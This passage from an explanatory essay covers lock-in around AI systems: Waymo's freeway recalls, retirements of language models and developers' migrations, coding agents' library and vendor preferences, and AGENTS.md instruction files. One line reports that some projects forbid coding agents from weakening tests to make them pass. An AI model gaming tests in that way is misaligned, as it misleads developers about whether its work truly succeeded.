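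California's DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV cited the construction zones and an incident on Interstate 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing the traffic. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which are outside the DMV's authority, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

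On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy. For now, it keeps the cars off freeways. Waymo also took interim steps in a recall over flooded roads earlier in the year, updating the cars' maps and tightening the weather limits on their operation while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA.

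Much as with the school buses, new software reached the cars quickly, but Waymo had not solved the underlying problem. By then the public had been using the freeway service for a year, with interruptions, and any habits passengers had formed did not keep it running.

The DMV told Waymo to prove that its cars can cope with construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return. The state could instead have tried to make roadworks easier for the cars. Caltrans already suggests ways to do this, including continuous lines where a work zone begins and wider reflective strips on cones and similar devices. Under the DMV's approach, Waymo has to fix the problem, and road crews don't adopt a new routine that they would have to unlearn later.

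### Two weeks for software, two years for a manual

These cases allow a rough comparison of speed.

| Change | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus update to 3,067 cars | 12 days to install | Austin recorded more violations |
| Freeway construction update to 3,871 cars | 13 days to install | Eight closed-lane incidents in five weeks that autumn |
| California's freeway ban | In force 5 days after the incident with the police | Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market |
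| California's version of the 2023 road manual | At least two years | Agencies can choose whether to follow the guidance |

The first two rows leave out the time needed to find the fault and write the fix. The correction took eight weeks from the first known school-bus case. Waymo filed a second recall in November 2026, nearly two weeks after it had completed the update, according to Claims Journal. That recall concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view.

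A regulator can also change a rule quickly if it only has to amend one company's permit, as the freeway ban shows. The exclusion-zone rules apply to every manufacturer, and the California DMV adopted them only after extensive public comment and review.

Self-driving software changes faster than roads do, which gives road agencies a good reason not to build around the faults of a particular system. By the time a city had repainted its streets to suit one version of Waymo's software, the company would probably have replaced it several times. Wider lines and cleaner roadworks are a safer investment because they are likely to help the next version and other companies' cars.

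Even general improvements could become hard to withdraw if cars came to need them. A company that trained and tested its cars only on roads with 6-inch lines might not notice that they did badly on narrower ones, and an agency that later narrowed the lines to save paint would create a hazard. This would be a form of lock-in, because the lines would have to stay wide to make up for a weakness in the cars. It would be less regrettable than most lock-in, since wider lines may help human drivers too.

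## What breaks when a model that software depends on is retired?

Waymo can install new software in all its cars in under two weeks. A company that sells access to a language model can change the model just as quickly, but the change also affects programs that other people wrote. Those programs use the model through an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that one program can send to another. Each request names the model and includes some text, called a prompt, and the model returns more text.

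Providers document the format of these messages but promise very little about the text in a reply, so a programmer who wants to use that text looks at some typical replies and writes code to suit them.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. According to Google's book on software engineering, once an API has enough users, it no longer matters what its developers officially promised, and "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody".

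The book's example is the hash set, a way of storing items so that a program can quickly check whether it has a particular one. The order of the items isn't guaranteed, but a program that lists them gets them in some order, and programmers write code that relies on it. That code breaks when engineers switch the hash set to a faster or more secure method. Some programming languages shuffle the order to prevent this. Even then, some programmers have used the shuffling as a source of random numbers, and their code would break if the shuffling stopped.

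Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes a case of such reliance. Google engineers wrote a function called GoodFastHash and noted in a comment that they might change its algorithm from time to time. Other programmers came to depend on its exact output anyway, in tests and in live systems that used the output to label stored data. Their reliance on this incidental feature delayed work to make the function faster and better, which is a modest form of lock-in.

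A language model has far more observable behaviour than a hash function, including the length of its replies, their layout, and what it refuses to do. Hyrum's law suggests that someone depends on each of these. But a model's replies to the same prompt usually vary a little, which has the same effect as the deliberate shuffling. A program that needed one exact wording would probably fail in its first week, and its author would fix it. Programs are more likely to depend on features that almost never vary, and those dependencies can break long after the author has stopped checking.

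### Fixing one model and breaking another

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways that dependence on a model builds up inside a company. An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. A *correction cascade* begins when a team needs a slightly different prediction and trains a second model to adjust the output of the first. Another team may then build a third model on the second.

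Suppose a courier company uses one model to estimate parcel weights from photographs, and its estimates are always 20% too low. The pricing team takes these estimates from a shared log and trains a second model on them. The second model learns to multiply the estimates by 1.25. The table shows what happens to a 10 kg parcel.

| Change | First model's estimate | Multiplier | Weight used for pricing | Error |
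|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 kg | 1.25 | 10 kg | 0 |
| First model half fixed | 9 kg | 1.25 | 11.25 kg | +1.25 kg |
| First model fully fixed | 10 kg | 1.25 | 12.5 kg | +2.5 kg |
| Multiplier removed | 8 kg | 1 | 8 kg | −2 kg |
| Both changed together | 10 kg | 1 | 10 kg | 0 |

The first team has a good reason to fix its model, because the staff who load the vans use its estimates directly. But as the estimates become more accurate, the pricing team's multiplier makes the company overcharge its customers more. The pricing team can't remove the multiplier first, because every parcel would then look too light. Sculley and colleagues call this an *improvement deadlock*. The two teams can end it by changing both models on the same day, if they know about each other. If the pricing team is an undeclared consumer, the first team may learn about it only when customers complain about their bills.

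The code that deletes a chatty model's opening line is a simple correction of the same type. A model provider knows which customers send requests but generally can't see what their programs do with the replies, so in this respect nearly all its customers are undeclared consumers.

### Different behaviour under the same name

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of correct answers to questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

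Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured behaviour, not ability. Every number in the test was prime, and they found that the March version called almost any number prime while the June version called almost none prime. The usual guess had changed, and the test counted only one guess as correct. The programming result had a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted those marks as errors without checking whether the code itself was right. (In a revised version of the study that included numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%.)

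The objection matters less to someone whose software depends on the model. A program that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working in June, no matter how good the code was. Removing the marks takes a line or two of code, but the programmer first has to notice them.

### How much notice do customers get?

Customers can often avoid silent changes by requesting a dated version of a model (a snapshot), but only until the provider retires it. OpenAI calls the announcement of a retirement *deprecation* and the date the model becomes unavailable *shutdown*. After that date, customers can't keep using the model as they could an old copy of an ordinary software library, because it runs on the provider's computers and they have no copy of it.

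Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, summarises the policies of three large providers.

| Provider | Notice for generally available models | Notice for previews | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Can be as little as 2 weeks | |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | | Gives "not sooner than" dates for current models, and preserves the weights of retired ones |
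| Google | Publishes an earliest possible shutdown date | At least 2 weeks | |

Preserving a retired model's weights, the numbers that define it, means Anthropic could bring the model back, but it doesn't keep a customer's program running in the meantime.

OpenAI's practice has varied a good deal, as its record in OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows:

- In March 2023 it listed four Codex programming models for shutdown after three days, although one of them appears again later with a shutdown date in January 2024.
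- In June 2024 it gave a year's notice for GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that could take in longer texts.
- In April 2025 it gave three months for a preview of GPT-4.5.
- In August 2025 it gave a year for the Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants.
- In April 2026 it gave six months for a large group of older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1.

In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period.

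The recommended replacement may not last long either. OpenAI advised users of o1-mini, which it shut down on 27 October 2025, to move to o4-mini. It shut down o4-mini on 23 October 2026, so a customer who switched on the last day could use the new model for less than a year.

Retirement is hardest on customers who have fine-tuned a model by training it further on their own examples. The fine-tuned model stops working on the same day as the model it was built on. Repeating the training on a newer OpenAI model is becoming impossible because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027.

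### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

The group of models that OpenAI deprecated in April 2026 went offline on schedule. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that the group included versions of GPT-4 and o1, and warned that programs still using the old model names needed changes. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included these models.

Batista mentions no outages, but that is poor evidence that little broke. Most failures of this kind occur inside one company's product, where only its users notice them, and four days is a short time for them to become publicly known.

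Intermediaries can also hide a retirement from customers. When OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4 in March 2026, Make, a platform for building automated workflows without code, told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that it would send their requests to GPT-4.1 and that outputs might vary slightly. The menu might still show the old model's name. Workflows kept running, but customers who missed the notice got different behaviour under the same name, much as GPT-4's users had in 2023. When two newer chat models were due to be retired in August, Make instead warned that workflows using them would stop unless customers picked a replacement.

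### What developers do when a model disappears

Kim's study offers the best available measurements. Kim searched GitHub, a website where programmers store code, for commits (saved changes with a short description) that mentioned a retired model along with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, dated from 2024 to September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and used the 3,933 that concerned models already shut down to study timing. The October shutdown came too late to be included.

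Of those 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown date. Two people checked a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations away from the retired model. The rest included false matches, such as updates to lists of models and changes that merely mentioned the name. False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so removing them raises the share of commits that came after it. For example, if 72 of 100 commits come after shutdown, and 75% of those but only 42% of the earlier ones are genuine, then 54 late and about 12 early migrations remain, and 82% are late. Kim's estimate is also 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 84%.

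The checkers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations in the sample as repairs to a working product. Another 45% looked like planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% were tidying up. Kim's description of these late migrations as coming "after the application had started failing" therefore goes further than the evidence. If the sample's shares hold generally, about a third of all migrations were repairs after a shutdown. Some of the other late migrations probably came from projects that nobody was using at the time.

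The repairs that did happen were often slow. Only 9% of late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and only 27% came within a month.

Kim also compared the late share with the length of notice. These are some of the larger cases.

| Model or service | Notice | Commits | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 days | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | 308 | 97% |
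| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 days | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 days | 217 | 14% |

The share of migrations that were late was 89% for Anthropic, 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Kim estimates from the OpenAI and Anthropic cases that making the notice 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by about three quarters. On that estimate, doubling the notice would lower a late share of 80% to about 60%.

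Much of the trend depends on the Assistants API, though. Two previews with almost identical notice, 181 and 183 days, had late shares of 59% and 97%. Kim points out that leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, not just changing a name, which may have made developers plan ahead. So a year's notice probably helps, but we can't separate its effect from that of the larger job using this one case.

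A shutdown date seems to have little effect on when developers migrate if the provider might move it. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and developers made a fairly steady 23 to 29 migration commits a week from February to July, with no rush around either date. By contrast, in the first week after several of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times the usual number of fixes.

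### Six lines of code

Most migrations were small.

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The last figure comes from only 62 commits. In the subset that the checkers confirmed as genuine, the median for the three more complex types ranged from 224 to 411 lines, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact number. A count of added lines also leaves out testing time, and fine-tuning a model takes work, such as collecting examples, that never appears in the code.

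Only 8% of the commits changed prompts. The simplest interpretation is that most programs did not need a particular model. If they had depended heavily on the old model's habits, one might expect developers to rewrite their prompts to restore those habits, or to change the code that reads the replies. The typical failure in the study also fits this interpretation. The old model's name returned an error and the feature stopped working, and switching to any capable model can fix that.

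But developers may also have failed to notice what changed. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that a program still works as before, and 11% of the commits added any test code. Some developers missed much larger problems. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the program had hidden the failure by catching the error and continuing to run. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Developers who missed failures like that would be unlikely to notice a new model giving slightly longer answers or refusing a few more requests.

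Each explanation is probably true of some projects, but the commits can't show how many. Someone could find out by following the same projects for several months after the change and counting later repairs to prompts and to the code that reads replies. The data may also leave out the projects that depended most on an old model, because Kim can't see those that gave up instead of migrating. It also excludes private commercial software, which companies with paying customers may test more carefully.

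A few complaints do describe lost behaviour. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one member objected to losing fine-tuned models that had taken a disproportionate amount of work to adjust. In another thread, *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, the original poster claimed that the replacements refuse more often and use a narrower vocabulary. That post is weak evidence, because another member replied that its errors were typical of AI-generated text and doubted that its author was a developer.

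### A contact centre replaces its model

The software firm Verint did test carefully, and found little dependence on the old model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the firm replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for contact-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. The model receives a question and some source texts and has to answer from those texts alone, in complete sentences and without phrases such as "according to my sources". It also has to put the answer in XML, a format that labels each part, and include a flag when it can't answer.

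The required XML format immediately eliminated two candidates, OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, because neither could produce it consistently. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added correctly formatted examples to its prompt. The XML requirement came from Verint's product and not from a quirk of Claude 3 Haiku, but it shows how a strict format in the surrounding software can rule out models before anyone evaluates the quality of their answers.

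Comparing the answers was harder. The team used another language model to judge them and checked its judgments against human assessments. On Verint's own test questions, the judge accepted about 90% of correct answers but also about 38% of wrong ones. A lenient judge makes models look more alike than they are. With those error rates, if the share of accepted answers rose from 80% to 85%, the share of correct answers would have risen from about 80% to 90%. Casey and colleagues corrected for this statistically and accounted for the uncertainty from their small samples.

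Most of the remaining candidates did better than the old model. Qwen3-32B answered about 10 percentage points more of Verint's questions correctly (90% interval 4 to 16) and gave "I don't know" answers 3% of the time, compared with the old model's 12%. Verint chose it as the main replacement, partly because it was cheaper and available in every region. For work with files, Verint chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

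The team had expected to adapt its prompt, which was developed for Claude 3 Haiku. For Nova 2 Lite, it tried rewriting the prompt by hand, following the provider's advice, and with two automatic tools. None of the three methods was clearly better than the old prompt on both sets of test questions. A rewrite from one tool lowered correctness by about 3 points on a public test, and the other tool's versions made the model say "I don't know" more often.

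This supports the first explanation of Kim's small commits, at least for a system with a narrow task and explicit instructions. The evidence is one company's report on its own product, and its private test had only 51 questions. The team was also replacing an old, small model with newer ones, whose better general ability may have made up for anything lost in the switch. Still, a prompt full of workarounds for Claude 3 Haiku's habits would probably have transferred worse.

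The prompt was easy to migrate, but much of the effort in changing models goes into checking that nothing has become worse. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and Casey and colleagues say that providers retire the underlying models about once a year. The company has to repeat the checks each time.

### Why retirements go ahead

These cases meet some of the conditions for lock-in. Software adapts to particular models, and for fine-tuned applications that adaptation is hard to replace. But that difficulty has rarely stopped a provider from retiring a model, and each retirement removes all the old model's quirks at once, including any that customers liked.

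One reason may be that customers seldom leave. Of the 2,236 migrations in Kim's data that named a new model, only 8% went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to switch providers. Customers therefore do most of the work of migrating, and the provider loses little business by making them do it. Farrell and Saloner's excess momentum fits this situation better than lock-in does, because the party that decides on the change doesn't do most of the work it causes.

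OpenAI has sometimes yielded to objections, as when it restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT for a while before removing it again in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that this removal would leave the API unchanged. It may also have yielded over one API model. Members of the developer forum objected to losing a March 2025 speech model because they found that its successor didn't follow instructions properly. In August 2026, OpenAI listed the older model as shut down on 23 July. In November, it listed the model as still available until 6 January 2027.

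That could be a reprieve or a clerical error. OpenAI doesn't explain it. Even if the complaints did save the model for a few months, the users who objected thought the older model was better, so this would not be lock-in in the sense of a quirk outliving a better alternative.

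## Is software being rewritten to suit AI coding tools?

When a provider retires a language model, the model's quirks disappear from the API, but some of what people built around those quirks remains. A few developers have changed their products to match models' mistakes.

### A feature that ChatGPT invented

Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that people can play back and edit. Holovaty (2025), one of the site's developers, describes in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* how he found screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in its error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters, which Soundslice couldn't read. He was mystified for weeks until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to import the tablature into Soundslice to hear it.

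The company considered posting disclaimers but decided to build the importer, which had been near the bottom of the list of software Holovaty expected to write that year. He was glad to help people but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way". The programmer Simon Willison commented that this was easier than persuading OpenAI to fix the model, though Holovaty doesn't mention asking OpenAI to do so.

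The importer made ChatGPT's claim true, so OpenAI would now introduce an error if it trained the model to say that Soundslice can't read tablature.

Instant, a database service, made a similar change. It had a single command, tx.update, for both creating and changing a record, but models kept writing tx.create, so its developers added that command too. In a discussion thread about Holovaty's post, a programmer called kragen says he deliberately asks GPT-4 to guess how his interface works, and changes the interface to match if the guess is better than his own design. In both cases the model's mistake was probably close to what a human newcomer would have tried, so the change should help people as well. The Soundslice feature is less general, because users looked for it only after ChatGPT told them about it.

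Models also invent the names of whole software packages. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and found that about a fifth of the packages named in the code did not exist. For commercial models, the rate was about 5%. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came back every time. This is a security risk, so the registries that distribute packages can't respond as Soundslice did. Their defences are mostly general ones that would still be useful if models stopped inventing names. For example, PyPI, the main registry for Python, can quarantine a suspicious package so that nobody can install it while staff investigate.

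### What do coding models choose?

Models may have a wider effect through the tools they choose when nobody specifies one. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library (a collection of ready-made code). The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks didn't use NumPy, a library for numerical work, but models used it in answers to 192 of those tasks. The models used pandas, a library for handling tables, in 58% of all tasks and never used Polars, a newer rival. The prompt told them to use an external library, which may have encouraged unnecessary ones, though other wordings gave similar results.

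The researchers also asked the models to write the first code for five projects where Python's slowness is a drawback, such as a fast trading platform. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a faster language. When the researchers asked the models to rank languages for these projects, the top-ranked language was the one the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations, so the models' choices look more like habit than considered judgement.

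Models also write code much better in some languages than in others. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% of them in Python but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, two languages with little public code. But some less popular languages did better than more popular ones. The same model solved 77% in Go and 71% in Rust, compared with 68% in C, which ranks above both in the popularity index the paper used.

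Newer models make different choices. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent 2,430 open-ended requests such as "add caching" to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using three models and four small projects. Claude Code picked Stripe for 91% of payment systems and GitHub Actions for 94% of automated testing and release systems. But in 88 opportunities, it never picked Redux, a widely used JavaScript library for keeping track of an app's data. So these models don't always choose the most common tool.

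Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the requests with two later models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Both more often wrote their own code instead of using an existing product.

| Model | Newest training data | Own code, all categories | Own code, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
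| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

Fable 5's most frequent choice also differed from the February results in 6 of the 19 categories Amplifying compared. Amplifying sells this kind of testing to companies that make developer tools, so it has an interest in persuading them that models' choices matter. The projects were small and new, and a model might choose differently for a large product.

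### Does popularity feed on itself?

A model that tends to choose common tools could make them more common, because developers accept its choices and publish the code, and the next model learns from that code. Twist et al. and Gu et al. both warn of such a loop, which resembles the increasing returns in Arthur's model of technology adoption.

The strength of the loop depends on how models choose. Suppose 60% of existing projects use library A, 40% use library B, and models choose the library for half of all new projects. If models pick A 60% of the time, as people do, A's share of new projects stays at 60%. If they always pick the more common library, it rises to 80%.

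Now suppose B improves, and 70% of the people who choose for themselves prefer it. If models still pick A for half of new projects, B gets only 35% of them, so a model trained on recent projects will keep picking A. If models chose for only a fifth of new projects, B would get 56%, and the next model would switch to it. In this example, the loop keeps A in the majority once models choose for more than about 29% of new projects.

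It isn't clear how close the real figure is. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects used coding agents. But it counted any project with a trace of an agent, whether or not the agent chose the libraries. The study is also almost a year old.

There is little direct evidence that the loop is operating. A popular framework has more code for models to learn from, but it also has better documentation and more experienced users, and any of these could attract the next developer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet separated AI's effect from that of existing popularity. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents proposing changes to projects chose libraries in line with each language's norms, and that the new libraries they added were mostly for testing and development. One would expect these results whether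 or not the loop exists.

A sudden change in which tool a model picks would make a better test. For JavaScript projects that needed a tool for working with a database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma 79% of the time, while Opus 4.6 picked Prisma's newer rival, Drizzle, every time. If coding agents drive adoption, then after Opus 4.6 came out, Drizzle use should have grown faster among developers who use Claude Code than among those who don't.

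The switch also counts against a strong loop, because Anthropic's models lost a strong preference for Prisma within one generation, before developers had abandoned it. Ong and Vikati present the switch as part of a "recency gradient", in which newer models pick newer tools. But according to Amplifying's later figures, both models' training data ended in August 2025, so newer data can't easily explain the change. The mix of data may have differed, or a later stage of training may have shifted the preference.

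### The first files in a project

A model's preferences matter less once a project has some code to copy. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested four agents on small additions to a web application. Each addition could work in two ways, for example by writing an ID as a number or as text. All four agents preferred the same option in each case when there was no relevant code to copy. When every existing file used the other option, the agents used that one in 359 of 360 trials.

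The agents had been instructed to follow the project's conventions, which partly explains this behaviour. But their choice also depended on which files used the less usual option. They adopted it 96% of the time when only the three files most closely related to the task used it, and 4% of the time when only three files from a neighbouring part of the application did.

An early choice can therefore outlast the model that made it, because later models copy it. The choice of a cloud provider may spread through a project in the same way. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from companies linked to cloud or AI services with three from companies without such links. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the comparison models on single requests, and 39.2 points more often when it worked as an agent building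 a ten-file project.

When Gemini chose Google in the first file, it also chose Google about 90% of the time in later files for unrelated tasks. But Gemini often chose Google anyway, so this may be the same preference repeated. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus gives a clearer sign of copying. It chose Alibaba in the first file only 4.5% of the time, but when it did, Alibaba made up 78% of its choices in the later files. That result comes from only about nine projects, and it concerns dependence on a vendor, which could remain even if the model lost its bias.

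Changing which option an agent uses can be easy if someone notices the pattern. Zhu and colleagues added a written rule to four open-source projects, telling the agent to use the option that the existing code didn't. The number of trials in which the agent completed the task and used that option rose from 0 to 117 out of 120. The rule applied only to new code, so a developer who wanted a consistent project would still have to convert the old files.

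### Notes written for agents

Many projects now keep such rules in a file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects in October and found at least one of these files in 26.3%. Among the 89 projects with the most stars, the share was 59.6%.

Most of the content in instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md would be useful to any newcomer, including how to build the software and what tests to run. Only 8.6% of projects with such files name a specific agent in their instructions. Where a project has both, CLAUDE.md usually just points to AGENTS.md, so developers are mostly writing one set of instructions for every model.

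A smaller part seems to respond to models' habits. Of the files with rules about writing tests, 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make it pass. Of the projects with rules about commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting an AI. The web framework Next.js automatically adds a warning that its interfaces may differ from what the model learned in training, and Zarzycki found this warning in 44 projects.

These files haven't made agents much better at solving problems. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files generated by models lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and raised costs by more than 20%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on success in 288 runs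 with two agents, but it used only 17 tasks and could have missed a moderate effect.

Specific facts can still save time. One project's file included a warning that its full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from five tasks and Khatri found it while looking for explanations afterwards.

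The results are consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents follow the instructions in these files. A rule can determine which of two workable options an agent uses, but it can't give the agent the skill to solve a harder problem.

Websites have a similar file, llms.txt, which offers language models a short guide to the site's important pages. Estimates of its adoption vary widely because they cover different sets of websites:

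- Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found one at 11.7% of the sites it sampled.
- PPC Land (2026) reports that a study of more than 3 million sites found 4,088 files in June 2025 and 36,120 in May 2026, which is still only about 1%.
- Among 137,210 domains in Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, 28% had the file.

Few website owners seem to have written these files by hand. Common Crawl found that templates produced more than two thirds of them, and that the website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%.

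There is also little sign that AI systems read them. In the Ahrefs data, 97% of the files received no requests. Coding agents made 10% of the requests to the rest and AI assistants 2%, while tools for auditing a site's search ranking made 21%, according to Search Engine Journal. The file is a plain list of links, so a site can keep or delete it with almost no effort, whether or not it proves useful.

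### Current documentation and cheaper rewriting

A coding tool that looks up current documentation has less need to rely on what its model learned in training. A developer quoted on Willison's blog in 2025 made a related point about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way for models to use other programs. Programmers write code that relies on an ordinary interface staying the same, but a model reads the description of an MCP interface afresh each time, so the owner can change the interface without breaking such code. Reading the current description doesn't help with code that a model has already written, which will go on using the old version of the interface.

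Reading the documentation doesn't always weaken a preference, either. Catal and colleagues gave some agents a list of comparable services from different companies. This cut Amazon's Nova Pro's bias towards Amazon from 51.0 to 10.6 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias towards Google rose from 13.1 to 19.6.

Coding agents may also make it easier to leave a familiar tool. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studied GitHub developers who started using Claude Code. They had been working in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month. In the month they started, they worked in about 2.5 more, which suggests that agents help people try unfamiliar languages. The increase shrank to 0.7 two months later and faded towards zero by the second half of the first year, so developers may not have kept using many of the languages they tried.

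Amplifying found a similar openness in the code that Fable 5 wrote for itself. In about a third of these pieces, Fable 5 named a commercial product that could replace the code later, and it usually kept that code behind a small interface to make the swap easy.

When programming takes less work, companies can readjust more easily after a model's mistakes are corrected, but they can also adapt to those mistakes more easily. If a feature like the Soundslice importer takes an afternoon to build instead of a month, more companies may build around a model's mistakes instead of waiting for a fix.

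### Would a correction break anything?

The first two conditions for lock-in are fairly easy to meet here. ChatGPT had an identifiable quirk, and Soundslice built an importer because of it. But the importer, like the new gene names, would still work if the quirk behind it were corrected, so nobody would have to undo anything. There is also no sign that the importer influenced OpenAI's decisions.

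Libraries come closer to meeting the third condition, because rewriting a finished product to use a different library can be expensive. But a new model doesn't force anyone to do that. Agents tend to copy the code already in a project, so a company can keep Prisma in an existing application while a newer model starts other projects with Drizzle. The cost of rewriting old applications therefore gives Anthropic little reason to keep an old preference.

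Most of the rules in AGENTS.md would also be harmless if the model's quirks were corrected. An instruction not to weaken tests does no harm to a model that never weakens them, whereas code that deletes the first line of every answer would remove useful text once the model stopped starting with an unnecessary line.

Small languages such as Erlang may be harmed more. If developers avoid Erlang because models write it badly, its libraries may fall out of date and its experts may move on. Even if a later model wrote excellent Erlang, that might not reverse the decline. In that case the quirk would not have been locked in, but it would have done lasting damage.

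## What happens to users' habits when a chatbot changes?

A developer can write down what they have learned about a model in a prompt or an instruction file, but most chatbot users just remember it. They find out which requests work and get used to the tone of the answers, and some come to feel that they know the chatbot personally. When the builder changes the model, these users have no file to edit, so they can adapt only by changing their habits.

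### Learning to use an image generator

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of a better model's benefit depends on what its users learn. Each participant had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts at reproducing one of 15 pictures by describing it to an image generator, and the best fifth earned a bonus. The analysis covers 1,893 people, each randomly assigned, without knowing which, to one of three OpenAI systems: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt.

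Software then scored how closely each image resembled the target. People using DALL-E 3 got closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, and wrote prompts 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers later ran each group's prompts through the other group's model.

| Prompts written by users of | Images made by | Gain in similarity score |
|---|---|---|
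| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 (baseline) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (could be chance) |
| DALL-E 3 with rewriting | DALL-E 3 with rewriting | 0.0069 |

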